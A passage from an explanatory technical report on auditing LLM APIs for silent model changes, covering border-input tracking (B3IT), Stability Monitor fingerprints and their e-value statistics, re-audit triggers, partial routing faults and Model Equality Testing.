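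Reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, are a bigger obstacle. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of the company's reasoning models had returned logprobs since the first, o1-preview. Partial access returned with later models that can run with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from early 2026, a developer got the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4, but requesting two or more alternatives caused server errors on all but GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 later began to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* got 20 from a snapshot of GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that does not reason.

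OpenAI's *model guidance* states that reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still withholds logprobs whenever a model reasons, auditors cannot track GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol this way. Even if OpenAI returned logprobs, these two models would be harder to track, because the probability of the first visible token would vary with the long, randomly sampled reasoning before it.

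In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return logprobs at least for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where model theft is not a threat. Chauvin also asks them to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure. Chauvin's team is still monitoring several APIs and plans a website with live results.

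## Detecting changes from text alone with border inputs

About three quarters of the endpoints on OpenRouter return text without logprobs. An auditor can still count how often each answer appears, but needs thousands of answers to detect a small shift. B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) reduces that number by using prompts whose answers change when the model changes even slightly. Timothée Chauvin and five co-authors describe the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presented at ICML in 2026.

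The prompts are border inputs, for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the output. If an auditor repeatedly sends the same border input at temperature zero and asks for a single token, the endpoint's answer varies.

### Why a near-tie reacts so strongly

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are in contention, and the logit of A exceeds that of B by a gap δ. At temperature T the probability of A is

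P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

Suppose a light retraining raises the gap by 0.01 (the figures are invented). The table gives the probability of A before and after retraining, for a prompt that started with a tie and one that started with a gap of 1.

| Temperature | Prompt with a tie | Prompt with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.9955% → 99.9959% |
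| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |
| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.99% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |

Dividing the logits by a small temperature T magnifies the gap between them. On the tied prompt, retraining created the whole gap, so lowering the temperature makes the change more visible. On the other prompt, A was already ahead, so at low temperature the model outputs A almost every time, both before and after retraining.

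For the tied prompt, an auditor who knew the old probability exactly would need about 250,000 answers at temperature 1 to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at a threshold of 0.05. The auditor would need about 2,500 answers at temperature 0.1 and about 27 at 0.01.

### The phase-transition theorem

Chauvin's team proved a general version of this. Write the change in the weights as a step of size ε in a direction h. Let J be the matrix that records how fast each logit moves as each weight moves, and let p be the list of token probabilities at temperature T. For small changes, the power of the best possible test on n answers depends only on n × ε² × SNR², where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio:

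SNR² = (1/T²) × hᵀJᵀ Σ(p) J h, with Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ

With two tokens this reduces to p(1 − p)d²/T², where p is the probability of A and d is the rate at which the gap changes in direction h. If k is the number of tokens that share the highest logit, then as T falls to zero

- SNR² → 0 when k = 1
- SNR² → ∞ when k ≥ 2, for almost every direction h

Both limits follow from the two-token formula. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while 1/T² grows without bound as T falls. The tied limit does not hold for changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount, which a random change does with probability zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, which outweighs the growth of 1/T².

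Real endpoints don't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Logits are real numbers, so exact ties should never occur, yet the team found many. They attribute this to rounding and to small variations in arithmetic that make servers answer identical requests differently. Those variations must also limit how sensitive a border input can be at temperature zero, where the software is supposed to pick the top token rather than sample. If retraining shifts the gap between the top two logits by less than the server's noise, both answers will remain possible.

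As the temperature falls toward zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but it jumps to a different value at exactly zero. Chauvin saw this jump across 93 endpoints from 38 providers and has no firm explanation. Exact ties after rounding could cause it if the software picks randomly between tied tokens at any temperature above zero but always picks the first one listed at zero.

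### Finding the prompts

B3IT starts with a long list of very short candidate prompts, mostly single tokens. The auditor sends each one three times at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three tries detect a border input with two equally likely answers 75% of the time. If a fraction f of the candidates are such inputs and the auditor stops testing a candidate once two answers differ, finding one takes on average 4/f requests with two tries per candidate and 4/f − 2/3 with three. Allowing four tries would take fewer requests than three only if more than three quarters of the candidates were border inputs.

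On nine small open models, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 candidates (0.5% to 6%) qualified as border inputs. On most commercial endpoints, the search takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then stores 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. At every later check, the auditor collects three new answers per input and compares them with the stored ones.

The team searched 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, 73% of the endpoints had at least one border input. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and counting endpoints that answer only after some paid reasoning raised it to 78%. About two thirds had the five border inputs that the standard procedure uses. The team excluded endpoints whose input and output prices averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens, so the figures are weak evidence about the most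 expensive models, which a regulator may care about most.

Whether a search finds border inputs also depends on the host. DeepSeek's own endpoint for V3.2 yielded none in 6,000 requests, while several other companies' V3.2 endpoints yielded dozens. In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens on Anthropic's API and none on Amazon Bedrock. A border input found at one provider had 2.4 times the usual odds of also being a border input at another provider of the same model. Between different models the ratio was only 1.07, so an auditor has to search each endpoint separately.

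### False alarms with three answers

The simplest way to compare old and new answers is to look at which tokens appear at all. This support-mismatch test declares a change if any token appears in one sample and not in the other. Suppose the model has not changed and k tokens are equally likely. With n₁ reference answers and n₂ later ones,

P(false alarm) ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

The first term bounds the chance that the reference sample lacks one of the tokens, which is negligible with two tokens and 50 answers. The second term bounds the same chance for the later sample. With two tokens and three later answers, it is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, the chance that all three answers agree. If an auditor checks five prompts and treats a mismatch on any of them as a change, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

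| Later answers per prompt | False alarm, one prompt | False alarm, five prompts | Average time to a false alarm, five prompts checked hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 76% | 1.3 hours |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% | 4 days |
| 20 | 2 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 12 years |

Missed changes are much less of a problem. The chance of missing a change is at most q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂, where q₁ is the fraction of the old model's tokens that the new model also produces, and q₂ is the fraction of the new model's tokens that the old model also produces. If the new model always answers A, then q₁ is 1/2 and q₂ is 1, and the bound is 1/2⁵⁰. Detection is still difficult because three A's in a row, which are certain after this change, are also fairly common without it.

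A better test on the same data would not solve this. The team proved that when a two-way tie collapses to one answer, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test on n answers from each model add up to at least 1/2^(n+1). That is about 6% for n = 3, far too high for an hourly monitor that relies on one prompt. Their test comes within a factor of ten of this bound.

The figure of 2 in a million also depends on an even split. If the rarer answer normally comes up 10% of the time, it will be missing from all 20 later answers in 12% of checks. The search does find such uneven prompts, though less often than even ones.

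### Averaging a distance over five prompts

In its experiments, the team used the total variation (TV) distance because calculating an AUC requires a score with an adjustable threshold, which a yes-or-no test does not provide. The TV distance is half the sum, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between a token's share of the reference answers and its share of the new ones. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for samples with no token in common. Spreading requests over several prompts also worked better than repeating one, with five prompts sampled ten times each doing better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

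Averaging also reduces false alarms. Suppose all five prompts split evenly between two answers in the reference sample. For each prompt, three later answers that all agree give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. Without a change, the average distance reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts give unanimous answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. If a mismatch on any one prompt counted as a change, the probability of a false alarm would be 76%. If a change leaves each prompt with only one possible answer, the average is always 0.5.

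A false alarm rate of one in a thousand is still too high for hourly checks on one endpoint, since it means a false alarm about every six weeks. Collecting 20 answers per prompt would help, but it would raise the yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices from $2.20 to about $15.

### Results on altered models

The team tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using TinyChange, the benchmark of deliberately altered models that Chauvin and colleagues built for logprob tracking. One model, OLMo-2, began every reply with the same token, so the team looked at its second token instead.

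With five prompts and three answers to each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. At the same price, the best other text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61. Raising its AUC to 0.88 cost $67 a year, and the team bases its claim of a thirtyfold saving on this difference. On models fine-tuned for a single step, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Logprob tracking was still somewhat more accurate, so it remains the better choice where an endpoint returns logprobs.

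### Twenty-three days on 53 endpoints

The field study began before the survey of 131 endpoints and used a separate set of 93. The team searched these for border inputs and monitored 53 that had them, collecting three answers per prompt once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule.

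That is 8 changes in 3.3 endpoint-years, or 2.4 a year per endpoint, compared with 0.86 in the logprob study. With so few events, the true rate could be from about one to nearly five a year, and the two studies monitored different endpoints.

The four-day rule protects strongly against chance variation in sampling. With even splits, the 1,219 daily checks would produce about one unanimous result by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of four in a row on the same endpoint would be about one in a trillion. However, the auditor has to wait at least four days after the first high reading before declaring a change, and the rule excludes changes in the first or last four days of the study.

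Requiring a change to persist gives less protection against false alarms when the noise also lasts. If batching determines which of two tied tokens the model outputs, a prompt whose answers split evenly in the afternoon might give the same answer all night, and a holiday week with little traffic could look like a model swap. An auditor should therefore collect the 50 reference answers at different hours and on different days.

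The threshold of 0.5 probably hid many small changes. If a prompt's reference answers were 60% A and 40% B, and a light retraining makes the model always answer A, the distance is only 0.4. If the model always gives the answer that was previously most common for each of the five prompts, the average stays below 0.5 and the rule never detects a change. A different model is easier to detect because it often gives new answers, which push the distance towards 1. The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest.

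A sequential test could use the same prompts with much less delay. Suppose an auditor sends each of five evenly split prompts once an hour, and an e-detector bets that each has settled on one answer, without knowing which. Each prompt's bet starts at half a unit and doubles with each hourly answer as long as the answer stays the same, so after n hours the product of the five is 2^(5(n − 1)). This passes 87,600, the threshold for an ARL of ten years, after five hours. Fifty reference answers leave some doubt about the old split, and allowing for any split between 35% and 65% increases the delay to seven hours. Both figures assume that every prompt settles completely and that the answers are independent before the change. The effect of server load makes independence doubtful.

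### The Together AI redirect

Only one of the eight changes is directly confirmed. On 29 January 2026, Together AI (2026) announced in its change log that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It described this and another redirect as "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior". Customers who wanted the old model could rent a dedicated endpoint.

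The redirect seems to conflict with Together AI's own policy. Its *Deprecations* page says the company redirects an old name after three days' notice if the new model is a compatible upgrade. For larger changes, such as a move from a text model to one that also handles images, it promises not to redirect automatically, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". Customers instead get two weeks with both models available and must change the name themselves. NVIDIA's *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512* (2025) describes the replacement as a model "with vision capabilities", while Mistral 7B handles only text and is half the size. Together AI nevertheless lists the redirect as "Same lineage, upgraded version". On 25 February, less than four weeks after the redirect, it withdrew the replacement from its shared service.

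Chauvin describes the two models as entirely different and says the company made the switch silently, "though with a public announcement". The change was disclosed, since the log named both models and the date. Detecting it shows that B3IT can catch a large swap on a live service without the provider's help, but not that it can catch subtle changes. The other seven detections could include false alarms.

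The team suggests a partial explanation for two of those seven, which affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the other two hosts may have done something similar. The evidence is weak because Together AI's log covers only its own service.

### Endpoints that hide their reasoning

B3IT needs the first token the model produces, but a reasoning model's first token is part of its hidden reasoning. The first visible token is a poor substitute, as it is for logprob tracking, because it could vary on almost any prompt after long reasoning.

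The team tried to switch reasoning off, and where that failed they allowed reasoning budgets of up to 2,048 tokens and read the first word of the reasoning. This makes each check more expensive, although an auditor who has paid for the full reasoning could compare it at every position for no extra charge. On two endpoints, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at Amazon Bedrock, the provider returned no reasoning text, so the team could not use the method. The abstract on the conference's website accordingly says that border inputs are easy to find on "non-reasoning" endpoints. An auditor cannot use the method on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, where customers cannot switch reasoning off, if the provider also withholds the reasoning text.

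### After a change

A border input usually stops being one when the model changes. Its prompt then has a single leading token and, by the theorem, is nearly useless for detecting the next change. Spare border inputs don't help, because the same change is likely to break their ties too. The old prompts are still worth keeping, because their answers should split again between the tied tokens if the provider restores the earlier model.

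To resume monitoring, the auditor has to search for border inputs again and collect 250 new reference answers. This costs very little, since the initial set-up averaged less than half a cent per endpoint in the field study. But at the usual pace of 15 requests an hour, a search of 1,500 requests and the new reference sample would take almost five days, during which another swap could go unnoticed. A faster search would shorten that gap, but a provider could easily spot a burst of meaningless one-token prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) identifies the repeated search as a drawback of B3IT and instead uses the same set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, before and after a change.

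## Stability Monitor and the difference between a model swap and a hardware change

Stability Monitor is the system that uses these fixed prompts. Jonah Leshin, Manish Shah and Ian Timmis of Project VAIL, with Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, presented it in May 2026 in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It needs many more requests than B3IT, but it also works on models with reasoning that customers can't switch off. Its alarms are harder to interpret because either a new model or new hardware can set them off.

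### A fingerprint of 800 first tokens

To make a fingerprint, the software sends each prompt several times, 800 requests in all, and keeps the first token of every answer. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar tokens close together. If a model writes out its reasoning, the software discards the reasoning and keeps the first token of the answer that follows. That token may vary a lot between requests, which makes border inputs unusable, but the software can still compare two distributions.

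Stability Monitor typically makes a fingerprint every few hours, and each one usually takes up to ten minutes. Assuming 20-token prompts and 10-token answers, a fingerprint every four hours would cost about $315 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used for logprob tracking, compared with $2.20 for hourly checks with B3IT. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost would be about $11,000 a year.

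### Energy distance

To compare two fingerprints, the software calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds them up. Let X and X′ be two answers drawn independently from the old distribution, and Y and Y′ two from the new one. Then

energy distance = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where ‖X − Y‖ is the ordinary distance between two vectors. The formula measures how much further an old answer lies from a new one than answers from the same period lie from each other. Under mild conditions it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

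Suppose a prompt has two possible first tokens whose vectors are one unit apart, and a swap raises the probability of one of them from 0.5 to 0.9. Two answers from the old model differ half the time, and two from the new model differ 18% of the time. An old answer and a new one differ half the time. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. A change from 0.5 to 0.55 would give only 0.005. If the tokens were near-synonyms, with vectors a tenth of a unit apart, both distances would be ten times smaller.

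As in logprob tracking, a permutation test on random splits of the pooled answers turns the total into a p-value.

### One baseline for every p-value

Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, initially the first fingerprint it took. It accumulates evidence from the successive p-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, it declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

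One way to accumulate evidence is to turn each p-value into an e-value, the payoff of a single fair bet. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that any decreasing, non-negative function will do, provided its average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One such function is

e = 1 / (2√p)

which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and a p-value of 1 into 0.5. If the p-values were independent, the auditor could multiply the e-values, and the product would be an e-process.

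But the p-values all depend on the same baseline fingerprint. If it is unrepresentative by chance, every later fingerprint will tend to look different from it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar problem, in which many new observations share one reference sample. It applies Fisher's method, which combines p-values by multiplying them, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In large samples, the true rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many new observations as reference ones, and it approaches 50% as that ratio grows.

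Stability Monitor's baseline is no larger than each fingerprint it is compared with, so the dependence is strong. If the software multiplied e-values from the formula above, nearly one baseline in five would make the product grow on average even if the model never changed, by a rough calculation assuming many prompts of similar influence. With such a baseline, a false alarm would be certain given enough time. A true e-process with a threshold of 20 would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising one.

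Leshin and colleagues might not multiply the e-values together. They write that they apply e-value methods from two general works to the p-values, but they don't give the conversion formula, combining rule, threshold or number of random splits. One of those works, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), includes multiplication, which is not valid with a shared baseline, but also includes rules that are.

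The table compares three rules at a threshold of 20. It assumes a fingerprint every four hours, 9,999 random splits, and a change after one year large enough to give every later fingerprint the smallest possible p-value.

| Combining rule | False-alarm guarantee with a shared baseline | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the e-values | None | 18 days |
| Average all e-values so far | At most a 5% chance ever, if the order of the fingerprints doesn't matter | 230 days |
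| Add e-values with weights fixed in advance, equal over five years | At most a 5% chance in five years, under any dependence | 2 years |

The condition for the running average holds if the fingerprints from the unchanged model are independent and come from the same distribution. A daily cycle would break it. Without that condition, the average of any fixed number of e-values is still valid, but a monitor stops whenever the average is high. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that validity at each fixed time does not cover this kind of stopping. For the same reason, the corrected threshold for Fisher's method in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) suits a single test better than a continuous monitor.

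An auditor could get both fast detection and a guarantee on false alarms by using a different baseline for each comparison. A year of monitoring would need about 2,190 baseline fingerprints, which would take roughly 15 days and $315 to collect at the start. The p-values would then be independent, so the auditor could run an e-detector with an ARL of ten years that would catch the change in the table after three fingerprints, or 12 hours. A single baseline of 8,000 requests would be a cheaper, approximate solution. By the same rough calculation, well under one in a thousand such baselines would make the product drift towards a false alarm.

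A separate problem is that the published p-value can be zero, because it is defined as the fraction of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. This common shortcut understates p-values by about one divided by the number of splits, according to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016). The formula above turns a p-value of zero into infinite evidence, so a single zero would raise an alarm. With 999 splits, an unchanged endpoint would produce a zero about every five and a half months. Using (b + 1)/(w + 1) avoids this, where w is the number of random splits and b is the number with a distance at least as large as the real one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is valid when the splits are drawn suitably.

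### Five changes on a local server

To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server, took a few hourly fingerprints, and then changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits | 1 |
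| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The temperature change was small. If only two first tokens were possible and the likelier one had a probability of 73% at a temperature of 0.7, its probability would be 76% at 0.6. The monitor needed 18 hours to detect the change, and would need three days if it took a fingerprint only every four hours.

Each change raised exactly one alarm, and there were no false alarms. This is weak evidence about long-term monitoring, since even 100 fingerprints with no change and no alarm would be compatible with one false alarm every six days, at one fingerprint every four hours. The changes also came early in the monitoring, which is when a change is easiest to catch if the software multiplies e-values, because the product shrinks while nothing changes.

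vLLM and Transformers are two programs that can run the same weights. Switching between them raised an alarm as quickly as replacing Qwen with Llama, so the speed of an alarm is a poor guide to its cause.

### Alarms from real providers

In November 2025, the team monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nearly every fingerprint from one host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm, but none from Moonshot's own endpoint did.

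Both companies received the same prompts and advertised the same model, so a general fault in the method probably does not explain DeepInfra's alarms. DeepInfra is also unlikely to have swapped models every few hours. It may have spread requests over different kinds of hardware or software, although Leshin and colleagues did not establish the cause. If each fingerprint had come at random from one of two fixed configurations, only about half would have differed from the baseline. Alarms at nearly every fingerprint suggest more than two configurations, or a mixture that kept changing.

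A real model swap on such an endpoint would have raised one more alarm among many. To monitor it usefully, an auditor would need a baseline that covered its normal variation, which would make small changes harder to detect. Moonshot's record shows that its outputs were stable, but an outsider could not tell from this which weights it was running.

In December, Stability Monitor flagged a model change at another host, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a physical machine failed. This is the only alarm from a real provider for which the team reports a confirmed cause, and the cause was not a model swap. A regulator that had published the alarm as a swap would have made a false accusation, even though the test had correctly detected a change. Project VAIL publishes its results on a website, Stability Arena, which it describes as "not a report card"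 in *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting*.

### Narrowing the cause

After confirming an alarm with new answers, an auditor can start looking for the cause by measuring the size of the change. The energy distance is suited to this and a p-value is not, because with enough data even a trivial change produces a tiny p-value. For an open-weight model, the auditor can get a baseline for the distance by running the approved weights on several kinds of hardware and software and measuring how far the fingerprints move. A change many times larger than any of those would point to a different model or a new system prompt. A change within their range could come from the model or from the hardware or software, since light retraining can alter the outputs less than a change of hardware does.

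An auditor can also compare a host with other hosts of the same model. Leshin and colleagues measure the distance between one host's fingerprints and the pooled fingerprints of all the others, then divide it by the median distance across hosts. If the distances for five hosts were 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20 (invented figures), the last host would have a ratio of 5. A host that jumps away from the group after an alarm has probably made a change of its own. A host that moves towards the group may have fixed a fault. If all the hosts moved together, the ratio might not change, and the auditor should check for a shared software update or a fault in the monitor.

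The auditor can also compare the new fingerprint with those of likely replacements, such as the next version of the model. In a two-day comparison of Kimi hosts, each host's fingerprints were closer to each other than to any other host's, so fingerprints can identify who is serving a model. A close match to another model would be good evidence of a swap, but it would not prove that the weights were the same. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes claims about a model's family, its version, the endpoint and the routing of a single request, and warns that evidence for one does not prove the others.

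These comparisons are much harder for a closed model, which may have only one host, so the auditor depends more on the provider's change log. A dated entry can identify the cause of a change, as Together AI's did for the redirect that B3IT detected. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because providers often don't log changes to hardware and software. According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the outputs of the same model, but it gives no dates.

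If the log has no entry for the change, the auditor can ask the provider. An explanation such as Parasail's is more convincing if the timing fits, and Stability Arena helps auditors check this by showing response times and error rates next to the alarms. A failed machine, for example, might well cause a burst of errors just before the outputs change. Deployment records would be stronger evidence than a reply, especially if they included hashes of the weight files before and after the alarm. Without these records, an auditor can often honestly report only that the outputs changed and the cause is unknown.

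### When a change should trigger a new audit

A regulator can act without knowing the cause of a change, because whether an approval still holds depends on the model's behaviour, which a change of hardware or software can also affect. The cause matters for deciding whether the provider broke a promise.

*Auditing a Moving Target*, a study by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich, tested how long a fairness audit stays accurate. Language models acting as venture investors read a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin. Each audit of a model on one pitch took 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the audits in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

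Two of the four models audited in 2025 had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 could be audited again under the same name. In 2025 it favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations of the amount invested. With identical prompts, the figure was 0.37 a year later and 0.38 five weeks after that. A joint test of nine such effects showed a change over the year (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

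The evidence that this snapshot changed is therefore moderate, and Facchini does not claim to know why it changed. A single repeat after five weeks cannot show how much the results normally vary. Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 showed a clearer change, from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while the API kept returning the same model name. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the weights, the serving system or chance was responsible.

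The bias towards elite universities persisted in all sixteen runs on the main pitch, but its form sometimes changed when a model was replaced. With DeepSeek's 2025 model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received €30,435 more on average. With its successor, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in average amounts fell to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

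Facchini proposes running new audits when the model changes instead of on a fixed timetable. The suggested triggers are a retirement notice, an announced redirect and a changed fingerprint. "Fingerprint" here seems to mean an identifier that the provider's server returns with each response, not a statistical fingerprint like Stability Monitor's. Facchini also wants providers to announce changes and to name the exact model version in every response.

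All three triggers depend on information from the provider, so none would catch a silent model swap. Notice can also be short. Facchini found stated notice periods of up to six months, but Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months for a model whose standard period was six. An outside monitor could provide a trigger that doesn't depend on the provider, but if every alarm led to a full audit, an endpoint like DeepInfra's would need one every few hours.

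A better rule would depend on what the auditor finds after confirming the alarm. A confirmed model swap should lead to a full audit, because the new model may differ in ways that no short test covers. For a hardware change or an unexplained alarm, the regulator could first run a shorter test of the certified behaviour, with a tolerance fixed at approval, and order a full audit if the result is inconclusive or outside that tolerance. The shorter test should measure both decisions and amounts where both matter, as the DeepSeek result shows.

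Approvals should still expire on a fixed date, because a monitor that checks only first tokens could miss a change that affects the rest of the answer. The expiry date limits how long such a change can go unexamined. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

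## Partial substitution and comparison with a trusted copy

The detection delays calculated so far apply to changes that affect every request, but some changes affect only a fraction of them. In August 2025, Anthropic began sending a small share of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The company took about a month to find and fix the fault.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests started going to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread over servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached all platforms by 18 September. Two more faults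 began on 25 and 26 August. One made some servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic normally released new software to small "canary" groups first, but it admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

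Similarly, in spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached different users on different schedules. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems they caused. The changes affected the tool and not the API, so monitoring the API would not have detected them.

### How dilution weakens the evidence

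Suppose a provider sends a share q of requests to a new model, Q, and the rest to the approved model, P. An auditor who can't tell which model gave which answer sees the mixture (1 − q)P + qQ. For small q, the divergence of this mixture from the approved model is roughly

KL ≈ (q²/2) × Σₓ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

Halving the share therefore cuts the evidence in each answer to about a quarter and, by the usual delay rule, makes the delay about four times as long. In the running example, the approved model gives answer A with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.9. With hourly probes and an ARL of ten years, the delays are:

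| Share of requests sent to the new model | Probability of A that the auditor sees | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 31 hours |
| 50% | 0.7 | 6 days |
| 16% | 0.564 | 58 days |
| 5% | 0.52 | 19 months |
| 0.8% | 0.503 | 63 years |

The last delay is longer than the ARL, so a false alarm would probably come first. Anthropic's routing fault lasted only six days after it worsened. Even if the share had stayed at 16%, an auditor would have needed about ten probes an hour to catch a change like this one in those six days. To catch it in the 24 days when the share was 0.8%, the auditor would have needed nearly a thousand probes an hour.

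The rule overestimates the delay when the new model gives answers that the approved one almost never gives. Suppose, using invented figures, that stray Thai characters appear in one in 100,000 answers from healthy servers and one in ten from faulty ones. If 16% of requests reach faulty servers, an hourly monitor for such characters would raise an alarm after about five days. At 8%, it would take about ten days, so halving the share only doubles the delay. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

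### Rollouts, platforms and sticky routing

Providers often introduce a new model gradually. The alarm rule in the logprob field study can miss a switch spread evenly over 20 days, but an e-detector accumulates evidence over time. In the running example, the Shiryaev-Roberts test would raise an alarm after about 16 days, when about four fifths of requests were going to the new model. A detector built for the exact rollout schedule would need about 12 days.

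A change may also affect none of the auditor's requests. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect those services. An auditor who tested Claude only through Amazon would have learned almost nothing about what Anthropic's direct customers were getting. Auditors therefore need to probe from the platforms, regions and types of account that the public uses.

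Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. If a provider's routing were sticky for whole accounts, and 16% of accounts always got the new model, an auditor with one account would have an 84% chance of never seeing the change. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one got the new model would be 83%.

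In that case, the auditor should keep a separate score for each account and average the scores. If one account in ten gets the new model and each sends one probe an hour, the alarm comes after about 37 hours. Pooling all the answers into one score would dilute the evidence and delay the alarm to about 15 days.

### What a trusted copy adds

With a trusted copy of the weights, an auditor can detect that the API has served the wrong model since the first day, which is not possible with a reference sample collected from the API. The auditor can also generate as many reference answers as it likes, which nearly removes the errors that come from a small reference sample.

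The comparison works only if the auditor runs the copy as the provider should be running it, with the same temperature, system prompt and prompt format. Otherwise the test may detect a difference in settings rather than in weights. Even with matching settings, the outputs won't be identical. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several providers with local copies of two open models on 100 prompts, always asking for the most likely token. No provider's output matched the local output exactly.

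### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole distributions of text by measuring how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If the provider runs the approved model, an answer from the API should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other.

Suppose the reference answers to a prompt are "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the API's are "the old fox" and "the old dog". The two reference answers agree in two positions, and so do the two API answers. A reference answer and an API answer agree in 1.5 positions on average. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), adds the two within-group averages and subtracts twice the average between groups:

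MMD = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1

The statistic has an expected value of zero if both groups come from the same distribution. The auditor averages it over all prompts and gets a p-value either by simulating the statistic with reference answers alone or by running a permutation test.

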